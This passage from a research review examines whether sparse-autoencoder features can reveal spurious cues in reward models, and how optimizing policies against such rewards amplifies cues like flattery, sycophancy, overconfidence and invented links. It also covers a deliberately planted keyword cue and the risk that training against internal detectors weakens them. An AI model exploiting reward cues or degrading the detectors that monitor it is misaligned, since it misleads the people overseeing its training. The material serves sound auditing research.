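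The teams also audited a policy, not a reward model. A policy can answer questions about itself and can be trained to hide its habits. A reward model returns only a score, so the auditor has to supply every response that might reveal a cue. However, the reward model has not been trained to conceal anything. The closest equivalent for reward models is the test by Wang and colleagues, in which a language model searched for planted biases using scores but no features.

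## Tests of the dictionaries: split, absorbed and missing features

Reading features reveals a cue only if the dictionary has a feature for the cue, the feature fires whenever the cue appears, and the feature's label describes what it responds to. Researchers have found that each condition can fail, but they worked mostly with SAEs on ordinary language models, so applying their results to reward models involves some extrapolation.

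### One cue spread over many features

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list every concept a model uses, each exactly once. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing SAEs of different sizes, mainly on GPT-2 Small, an early open language model.

Researchers copied features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved, the new feature captured something it had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already covered the same information and now counted it twice. They found both kinds of feature. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, reconstruction error was 22% higher than elsewhere for the smaller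 SAE and 13% higher for the larger one.

Many of the overlapping features were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller SAE, an effect called feature splitting. Others combined several smaller features. For example, a dictionary with three colour features and three shape features needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one, so the pressure for sparsity favours the combinations.

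To look for features that combine several concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

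A large dictionary may therefore have features for lists in recipes and lists in software guides, but none for lists in general. The labels of these features may describe the subject but not the format. One Markdown feature in SteerRM, for example, had a label about software installation.

Splitting can also hide a cue from a reviewer who looks only at large weights. Suppose a reward model has 20 features that respond to heavy formatting, each with a weight of 0.05. Each feature's activation is 1 on a heavily formatted answer and 0 on the same answer in plain prose. Together they add 1.0 to the formatted answer's score, so the model predicts that people will choose it over the plain version about 73% of the time. A reviewer who inspects only weights above 0.1 sees none of these features.

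Testing the features one at a time doesn't help much either. Setting one weight to zero lowers the bonus to 0.95 and the predicted preference for the formatted version to 72%, which looks negligible. Even if the reviewer recognises ten of the features and removes them all, a bonus of 0.5 and a predicted preference of 62% remain. Something similar may have happened in the LessWrong study, where removing five features left part of the penalty on web addresses in place.

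A lower threshold would catch the 20 features in this example, but in SARM-4B it could also add thousands of others to the list. It is easier to score a matched pair, which shows the full 1.0, and then add up the contributions of all the features that changed.

The example assumes that the 20 features activate together. If each formatted answer activated only one of them, that feature would have to supply the whole bonus. The reviewer would notice its large contribution but might mistake the bonus for a narrow quirk, such as a preference for lists in recipes.

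### A general feature that stays silent

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire in some cases where it should, because a more specific feature fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this by looking for the SAE features a language model uses to identify the first letter of a word, a convenient test because the right answer is always known.

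One feature in an SAE for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 seemed to detect words that start with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", which instead activated a feature for that specific word. The S component in the direction of the "short" feature was about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly as much information about the letter. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Ablating the feature had no significant effect when they first removed the S component from its direction.

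The pressure for sparsity also explains this. The word "short" always starts with S, so describing it straightforwardly takes two active features, one for the word and one for starting with S. The SAE can use just one by building the S component into the "short" feature and switching the general feature off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second occurred only alongside the first, the SAE's feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present. Reconstruction was still perfect, so reconstruction error does not reveal absorption.

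Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature has clearly replaced it.

Flattery has the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption, since praising someone's business plan is always a form of praise. If a dictionary has a general feature labelled "flattery" and a narrower one labelled "feedback on business plans", the narrower feature may absorb the praise, leaving the flattery feature inactive on replies about business plans. A reviewer who sets the flattery feature's weight to zero and tests the result with "What an insightful question!" will find that the bonus has gone. But a reply that praises a hopeless business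 plan still gets its bonus through the other feature, and that praise could cost the user a lot of money.

Reading the texts that activate the flattery feature wouldn't reveal the flattering replies that don't activate it. To find those, the reviewer would have to write flattering and plain replies on many subjects, then look for pairs where the flattering version scores higher but doesn't activate the feature.

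We don't know how often this happens with flattery. Chanin and colleagues tested features for a word's first letter, which is sharply defined, and tone may behave differently. A dictionary will also develop a separate feature for praise of business plans only if such texts are common enough in its training data. SARM-4B allows 192 active features, more than most of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied, which should reduce absorption. However, they found that in SAEs with many active features, first-letter features tended to fire on too many words that start with other letters.

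### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction error contains information the model uses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divided the error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into a part that a linear function of the dense activations could predict and a part that it could not. The predictable part made up between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE.

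The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries get larger, which suggests that it includes features the smaller dictionaries haven't learned. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionaries whose widths differed by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features was similar. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed less of its input, and its features were harder to describe. Neither part is just noise, since both affected the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

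Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly, so a larger dictionary may still miss a cue. A linear probe on the dense activations can use information the SAE fails to reconstruct, but the reviewer must suspect the cue before training the probe.

SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look reasonable. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

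This is somewhat reassuring for SARM, which uses TopK, but even TopK missed more than half of the features. The features a dictionary learns also depend on its training text. Zhang and colleagues trained SARM's dictionary on web text, where an assistant's opening compliment or closing offer of help is probably much rarer than in preference data. An SAE trained on responses would be more likely to learn features for these.

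Dead features are a smaller problem. These dictionary entries never fire or, in the definition used by Korznikov and colleagues, fire less than once per million tokens. They made up only 0.1% of the features in that paper's fully trained SAEs on a real language model. A dead feature adds nothing to a score, so it can't hide a cue in the responses under review, but it takes up space that another feature could have used. TopK training often includes an extra loss that makes dead features useful again by training them to reconstruct part of the error.

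Which features an SAE learns also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the two as shared if both their encoder directions and their decoder directions were similar. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others.

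The unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

When a feature appears in only one dictionary, the other may still represent the concept but divide it up differently. Even so, a reviewer who finds no feature for flattery can't conclude that the reward model ignores flattery, since a dictionary trained with another seed might have one. SARM's design makes this more of a concern, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with TopK than with older SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations. They also found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features. Training several dictionaries and reading the features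 of each would help, but reviewers would have more to read.

### Where a cue can hide

The consequences of an incomplete dictionary depend on how the reward model uses it. Write x for the dense activations, x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction and e for the error, so that x = x̂ + e. If an ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of these activations, the score also has two parts:

r = w · x̂ + w · e

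SARM computes its score from the feature activations alone. If a cue raises the score, at least one feature's contribution must have changed, and the reviewer can list every change. This is an advantage over attaching an SAE to a finished model. The cue can still be hard to recognise if it is split among small contributions, absorbed into a feature labelled as something else, or encoded in how strongly several features activate.

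A missing feature doesn't protect SARM from a cue either, since preference training can still encode length in features with other names.

SparseRM falls between the two cases because it projects the dense activations x, not the reconstruction, onto its features' directions. The error e can have a component along a feature's direction, so information the SAE didn't capture can still affect the score.

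When an SAE is attached to a finished reward model, the second part of the formula, the error, directly affects the score. Suppose the formatted version of an answer scores 1.0 higher than the plain one, with 0.6 of this coming from features and 0.4 from the error. Ablating every formatting feature while keeping the error leaves a bonus of 0.4, which can be detected by comparing the matched pair but can't be explained by any feature.

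The reviewer could instead discard the error and run the rest of the model on the reconstruction, as SteerRM does. The remaining 0.4 would then disappear, along with any legitimate information in the error. But the result would apply to an altered reward model, and the original would still have the full bonus. Chanin and colleagues kept the error in their experiments to avoid changing the model's output. A reviewer who discards the error should at least compare scores with and without it before ablating anything, particularly in layers where reconstruction is poor, as it was above layer 9 in the SteerRM experiments.

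An attached SAE can also miss a cue when the model copies the information to another token. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 because the model had by then copied the information about a word's first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating features at the word had little effect. A reward model usually computes its score from the final token, so an SAE at a late layer may show a compliment at the start of a response even though the score no longer depends on the activations there.

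### Interpretability scores for random features

A feature's label usually comes with a score for how well it predicts when the feature fires. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether a high score shows that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the features fired.

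For the larger models, the scores were often similar whether or not the model had been trained. This can happen because a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time it appears. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and a feature that fires on one word is easy to describe. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every word new random input values each time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

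In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. In the random models, they still responded mostly to one or a few words. A good average score may therefore come largely from simple features. These are enough for a reviewer looking for emojis or bullet points, but detecting flattery or a confident tone probably requires more abstract ones.

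Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test with a trained language model, Gemma 2, and partly random SAEs. In the mildest version, the SAE's feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points during training. The labels for this SAE's features predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, versus 90% for an ordinary SAE. It also did as well as the ordinary SAE on a test of changing one fact without changing another, such as moving Paris to Japan but keeping the language people speak there the same.

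However, this version is less random than it appears. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could also reach a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that the SAE learns. With fixed random directions, the score on the fact test fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6, and the share of variation the SAE reproduced fell from 85% to 58%. With a random encoder, which fixes in advance what each feature responds to, only about 30% of features had labels that were more than 70% accurate. Learning clearly improves the dictionary, although common tests don't always show it.

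One of those tests picks the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. At one setting, an SAE with fixed random directions and the ordinary SAE both reached 70% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. If a reviewer searches a large dictionary for a flattery feature and finds one that fits a few examples, that match may also be due to chance, so the reviewer should test the feature on new examples.

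Better tests may distinguish good dictionaries from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs that people had labelled with the concepts they contain. Scores based on matching features to these labels fell sharply when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained SAE or random activations. Several other measures did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from these replacements. Matched pairs could provide similar labels for reward models, because researchers know which version contains the cue.

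Some labels may still be useful for catching spurious cues despite these results. A reviewer needs a feature that fires reliably on the cue and a measurement of its effect on the reward, and even a random feature could meet both requirements. But a high average score for the labels doesn't show that the dictionary covers the cues the reward model has learned. Zhang and colleagues' version of SARM with a random layer in place of the encoder would be a useful control. If GPT-4o could label that version's features about as well as those of the ordinary SARM, clear labels would be weak evidence that SARM's dictionary is good.

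### Repairs to the dictionary

The simplest way to handle splitting is to group related features and add up their contributions. In the example with 20 formatting features, a reviewer who knew that they belonged together would see one contribution of 1.0. Leask and colleagues' method for comparing dictionaries suggests a way to form such groups. They linked features in a small SAE to features with similar directions in a larger one, so the narrow features linked to the same broad feature can be treated as a group.

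Grouping features by the similarity of their directions won't always find the right group. In the "short" example, the absorbing feature had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for the letter S, well below the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used. Grouping the features that change together across matched pairs should work better for absorption, but only if someone already suspects a particular cue. Chanin and colleagues suggest building the grouping into training, with penalties that treat related features as a unit or arrange them in a hierarchy, but they did not test this.

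Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt at such a hierarchy. They contain several nested dictionaries, each adding features to the smaller one inside it. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations by itself, without the more specific features in the larger dictionaries. Training therefore favors keeping the general features working.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, as did two of the other three SAE types. The Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. This is evidence that nesting doesn't stop SAEs from missing rare features. It is little evidence about absorption, because the artificial features occurred independently and so had no hierarchy.

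Researchers can also fit a small dictionary to the task. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the purpose, since no size gives a complete list of basic features. A small dictionary should reduce concept splitting, absorption and disagreement between seeds. Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in narrower SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that narrower SAEs agree more between seeds. A person can also read all of a small dictionary's features, as with the 32 in WIMHF.

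A small dictionary leaves out more features, as the 657 unmatched features in GPT-2 show. Training it on preference data instead of general text should help, because its limited set of features can then represent the ways responses differ. Even so, WIMHF found many additional features in Community Alignment when its dictionary grew from 32 features to 128. It would be reasonable to start with a small dictionary for the common cues and then search larger ones for rarer cues. BiasReducer reserves a feature for each known cue, which makes those cues easier to track but doesn't help with unknown ones.

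### Reading neurons instead

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe the model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. They used this to trace which neurons cause a particular behaviour. The finding challenges the belief that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be readable, on which the case for SAEs partly rests.

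Using the reward model's own neurons as features would avoid several problems with SAEs. The neurons are already part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no second network whose features depend on a random seed. They also aren't subject to an SAE's sparsity rule, which can stop a general feature from firing when a more specific one does. But a cue can still be spread over many neurons, and each neuron still needs a label. Even a sparse description may be hard to read, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

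There is little evidence on reward models. Shinoda and colleagues intervened on neurons and hardly changed accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, but they chose the neurons by correlation, which may have been a poor way to find the ones that cause the bias. Comparing neurons and SAE features on the same reward model and matched pairs would be more informative.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its former main goal, which SAEs were meant to serve, of breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. One concern is that newer models do more of their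 reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written output may miss problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

These decisions are only weak evidence against using SAEs to audit reward models. A team may set aside the search for a complete explanation because other work is more urgent, and an audit doesn't require one. An incomplete dictionary is useful if it reveals even one unsuspected cue, as long as the reviewer doesn't take the absence of other suspicious features as proof that the reward model is sound.

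## What happens when a policy is optimized against the reward

Most of the evidence so far comes from audit data, the fixed responses on which researchers examine a reward model. Developers use the reward model to score other responses, either those a policy writes during training or the N candidates in best-of-N sampling. Optimization changes which responses appear, so a cue that hardly matters on audit data can become common in the policy's answers.

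### How optimization magnifies a small bonus

Under the usual penalty for drifting away from the original policy, the best possible policy has a simple form. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the original policy gives response y to prompt x, and β for the strength of the penalty. The optimized policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any response that opens with a compliment, and 1% of the original policy's responses do so. When two responses are otherwise equal, the bonus raises the predicted probability that the one with the compliment is preferred from 50% to only 55%, which would barely affect accuracy on a benchmark. But with β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by e⁴, or about 55. The share of responses that open with one rises from 1% to about 36%, assuming the reward model otherwise scores responses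 with and without compliments the same.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and found that optimizing harder against a learned reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Lamparth and colleagues recently showed that corrected reward models can fail too. They used best-of-N sampling to test two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One was the linear probe of Fein and colleagues. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so it appeared to remove almost all of the length bias.

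That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four recent reward models scored longer responses lower after the correction, and for three of them this negative correlation between length and score was stronger than the original correlation. On school mathematics, all five models ended up scoring longer responses higher. On AlpacaEval, the correction lowered the quality of the selected responses in two cases and raised it in two others. It also lowered accuracy on mathematics by 3.6 percentage points in one case. The probe did better and still improved the results for four of the five reward models.

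### Linear reliance and the removal of one cue

To explain such failures, Lamparth and colleagues take a list of measurable properties φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length and confidence, and find the weighted sum of these that best approximates the reward on the audit data. If Φ is the column of properties and E is the average over the audit data, the weights are

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

Each entry gᵢ is the reward model's linear reliance on property i. It's an ordinary regression coefficient, which estimates how much the reward changes when property i increases by one unit and the other properties stay the same. The standard way to remove a cue is to subtract its term:

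r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

On the audit data, the new reward has exactly zero linear reliance on property i, and its reliance on every other property is unchanged. A developer who repeats the measurement on the same data will therefore always find that the correction worked. But every coefficient could be different on the optimized policy's responses.

### What can happen after the removal

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy optimized against r with one optimized against r′. The outcome depends on whether average true reward rises or falls and whether the average level of any other spurious cue changes.

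| True reward | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case subtracting less will fix it. It can also happen because the property carried real information about quality, and rescaling the correction generally won't help with that. The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to estimate gᵢ, so the same method might succeed with human-labelled data and fail with data labelled by a language model.

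The classification counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also made responses less sycophantic would be a "contaminated" success, though most developers would welcome it.

### An example with two correlated cues

In this invented example, a reward model computes

r = length + 0.5 × confidence + accuracy

Length, confidence and accuracy are each measured in standard deviations from the original policy's average. The true reward is accuracy alone, so length and confidence are spurious cues. Longer responses from the original policy tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.6), since hedging takes words. They also tend to be more accurate (0.3). Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

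If the properties follow normal distributions and β = 1, optimization shifts each property's average by the sum of the reward's weights, each multiplied by the correlation between that weight's property and the one being shifted. Before the developer removes the length term, confidence shifts by 1 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −0.1. The table shows all the shifts before and after the removal.

| | Optimized against r | Optimized against r′ |
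|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Confidence | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Accuracy | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length stops responses from getting longer, as intended, but it also makes them more confident and less accurate. The weight on confidence was 0.5 both before and after the correction, but the reward for length had limited confidence by favouring long, hedged answers.

Suppose the developer applies the same correction to the same reward model but starts from a different policy. Removing the length term changes each property's average by the negative of its correlation with length, which gives four outcomes.

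| Longer responses from the original policy are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident, less accurate | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| Less confident, less accurate | +0.6 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| Less confident, more accurate | +0.6 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| Equally confident, more accurate | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

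### Why audit scores can't distinguish these outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four original policies that lead to these four outcomes with the same reward model, correction, true reward and audit data. Any score computed from the audit data is identical in all four cases, including benchmark accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and linear reliance itself. These scores therefore can't be used to distinguish real removal from a shift to another cue, even if someone knows the true reward of every response in the audit data.

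The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also requires audit data from a source other than the starting policy, which is normal for benchmarks because their responses come from many models. With enough responses from the starting policy, a developer could in principle use the formula for π to predict what optimization will do, but in practice strong optimization favours responses too rare to appear in a sample. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

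Scores based only on rankings also don't reflect the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Removing a cue usually changes the scale, so it can strengthen or weaken the optimization without affecting benchmark accuracy.

A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome if they optimize one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compare the two policies' responses on the true reward and every spurious cue. This is true almost by definition, because these quantities define the outcomes. But they are hard to obtain, because nobody observes the true reward directly and someone has to list the spurious cues.

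In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N sampling or a short training run with at least two starting policies, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A good result rules out substitution only among the cues the developers measured. Averages can also hide changes, for example if half the responses become more confident and the other half less confident.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

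Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training by using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork's Llama-based reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. The table compares training with no penalty (λ = 0) and with the strongest penalty (λ = 8). TriviaQA is a set of factual questions with free-form answers. AUC here measures how well the model's stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

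| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also became more confident and answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

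The theory suggests that the reward model's preference for confidence caused the drop in accuracy, but this is less clear. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A penalty on length might also lower accuracy directly, by discouraging the model from working towards an answer. Training another policy on the length penalty alone would help separate these explanations. The researchers also chose λ by hand instead of estimating the reward model's reliance on length, so overcorrection could have caused part of the harm.

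Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, although Lamparth and colleagues found elsewhere that it was linked to length. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, but this correlation doesn't guarantee that training with one will make a model more sycophantic.

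A survey of 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning found that none reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without side effects. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them in new best-of-N tests. Another twelve measured an improvement in the policy's responses but not the effect on other spurious cues. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the true reward of a policy's responses at all. None of the 30 measured the confidence expressed in those responses, although a length penalty is likely to affect it by discouraging hedging. This is a demanding standard, and missing evidence doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

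### What a feature readout can add

Features could widen the list of cues that developers track. With SARM, a gain in a policy's average reward during training divides among the features just as the margin between two responses does:

gain = Σ wᵢ × (average zᵢ after training − average zᵢ before training)

A reviewer could sort the features by their share of the gain and read the top of the list. If a feature labelled "Closing offer of help" accounted for a fifth of the gain, the reviewer would have a cue to investigate without having suspected it. Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy separately can't reveal a cue that the reviewer hadn't thought to track.

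Setting a SARM feature's weight to zero removes its contribution to the reward for every response, including those the policy hasn't written yet, whereas a regression coefficient is fitted only to the audit data. But the policy can still switch to another cue. In the example above, confidence rose even though the length term had been removed from the reward.

The readout covers only cues that the dictionary represents and the labels describe. A cue that is split, absorbed or mislabelled could account for much of the gain without anyone recognising it, and no feature measures the true reward. The dictionary may also fit the new responses less well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an SAE trained on text in which gender and profession are correlated. An intervention on one of its features might fail on text without that correlation.

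The open-source library *reward-lens* (2026) can estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a conventional reward model's score. Its validation used about 695 fixed RewardBench pairs for each of two reward models, so it did not test the method on an optimized policy.

### SARM under best-of-N

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested SARM on a policy they had trained to connect a cue with quality. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the policy's responses were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the topic, while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

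SARM did not favour the keyword itself in a test on 1,000 pairs of responses with similar content, one with "AI" and one without. It scored the version with "AI" higher in only 13.8% of pairs. But when SARM was then used to select responses from the policy by best-of-N, the share that mentioned "AI" rose with N. Three reward models without sparse features behaved the same way. The table shows average scores, which are on a different scale for each model.

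| Reward model | Matched pairs, with "AI" | Matched pairs, without | Policy's responses, with "AI" | Policy's responses, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Skywork | 3.18 | 7.70 | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| URM | 8.96 | 10.53 | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 2.75 | 3.11 | 2.44 | 1.42 |

In the matched pairs, the keyword "AI" lowered a response's SARM score by about 0.03 points. Among the policy's own responses, those with "AI" scored 0.09 points higher than the rest because they were much better, which outweighed the penalty. SARM was right to select them, given the alternatives. When Hahm and colleagues used SARM to select responses from two ordinary policies, mentions of "AI" fell slightly as N rose from 4 to 16, from 15.6% to 13.4% for one policy and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other.

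Neither feature weights nor matched pairs can reveal this problem. If SARM has a feature for mentions of AI, a reviewer would probably find that it lowers the score and conclude that the keyword is not a concern. Comparing the feature's average activation on selected and unselected responses would reveal the increase. A reviewer who already suspected the word could also find the increase by counting it. Hahm and colleagues didn't examine SARM's features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features would have helped.

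The danger is greater when a reward model learns from such a policy's own responses. Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank the responses by quality and built preference pairs from the best and worst. In 41% of these pairs, only the chosen response mentioned "AI", and in 0.1%, only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs favoured the keyword in 76.9% of matched pairs, so it had learned a spurious cue from judgements of quality. Reinforcement learning against it raised the share of responses with "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Training an ordinary policy against a similar reward model raised it from 10.0% to 21.4%.

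### Training policies with feature scores

Other researchers have used internal features in training the policy itself. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) first used SAE features to predict what a policy would learn from Dolci, an open preference dataset. They grouped features that often occur together, which reduces the problem of feature splitting, and measured how much more active each group was on chosen responses than on rejected ones. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci with direct preference optimization (DPO) and measured the groups' activity again in its responses.

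The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, explained 58%. These predictions covered flattering replies to speculative physics questions and links added to answers on sensitive topics. Both became more common after training, and the links were almost always invented.

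This is good evidence that features can help with discovery, since the search found these behaviours before training amplified them. The 90% figure is less informative about completeness, because the same SAE measured both the prediction and the result, so any cue it misses would be absent from both.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the policy from learning unwanted cues by subtracting a weighted cue score from the reward, r′ = r − λs, where s is the score and λ is its weight. They computed s from SAE features, linear probes or other detectors. For formatting, they penalized one of five cues at a time (bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes) and counted all five in the policy's responses. Most penalties also reduced the other four cues. Penalties based on SAE features changed the other cues less, but they also reduced formatting less overall. The researchers suggest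 that SAE features for bold text may be split by context, such as Markdown and LaTeX, so that penalizing some of them misses the rest.

Sycophancy was harder to reduce. On general tests, a stronger penalty only returned the model's sycophancy to about its level before DPO, and very strong penalties lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and apart from the physics questions, the preference data contained few clear examples of sycophancy for the penalty to act on.

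DPO is also a mild test of a feature-based reward because the policy learns from a fixed set of responses. The detector never scores new responses that the policy generates as it is optimized for a higher reward.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test in *Features as Rewards*, but with probes instead of SAE features. At the interpretability company Goodfire, they trained probes on the activations of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to recognise false claims and judge attempts to correct them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write corrections that the probes scored highly. The probes took their input from a frozen copy of the original model, so training the policy couldn't change the activations they received for a given text.

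The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in false claims, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Only 10 percentage points come from the trained policy making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 come from inserting corrections while the model is writing a response, which makes the rest of the response more accurate, and 13 come from the corrected claims themselves. The policy made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections when they read the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's.

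This shows that a policy can learn something useful from an internal signal without the signal quickly becoming unreliable. But training against an internal detector can weaken it, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards might fail under further optimization. The main run had 360 training steps. The probes also target false claims, whereas an SAE-based reward depends on hundreds of features, many with uncertain labels.

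### Whether features survive a change of wording

Tracking features during training works only if they respond consistently to the same content. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checking how often features stayed active after a text was reworded without changing its meaning. Features that were active at least half the time stayed active in over 95% of cases. Rare features, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, stayed active in only 65% of cases with the smallest SAE and 58.5% with the largest.

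The number of features allowed to be active mattered more than dictionary size. Raising that number from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the figure for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three dictionary sizes. SARM-4B allows 192, but its layer has over five times as many dense activations as GPT-2's, so relative to layer size it is close to the setting with 32. Nobody has measured how stable SARM-4B's features are.

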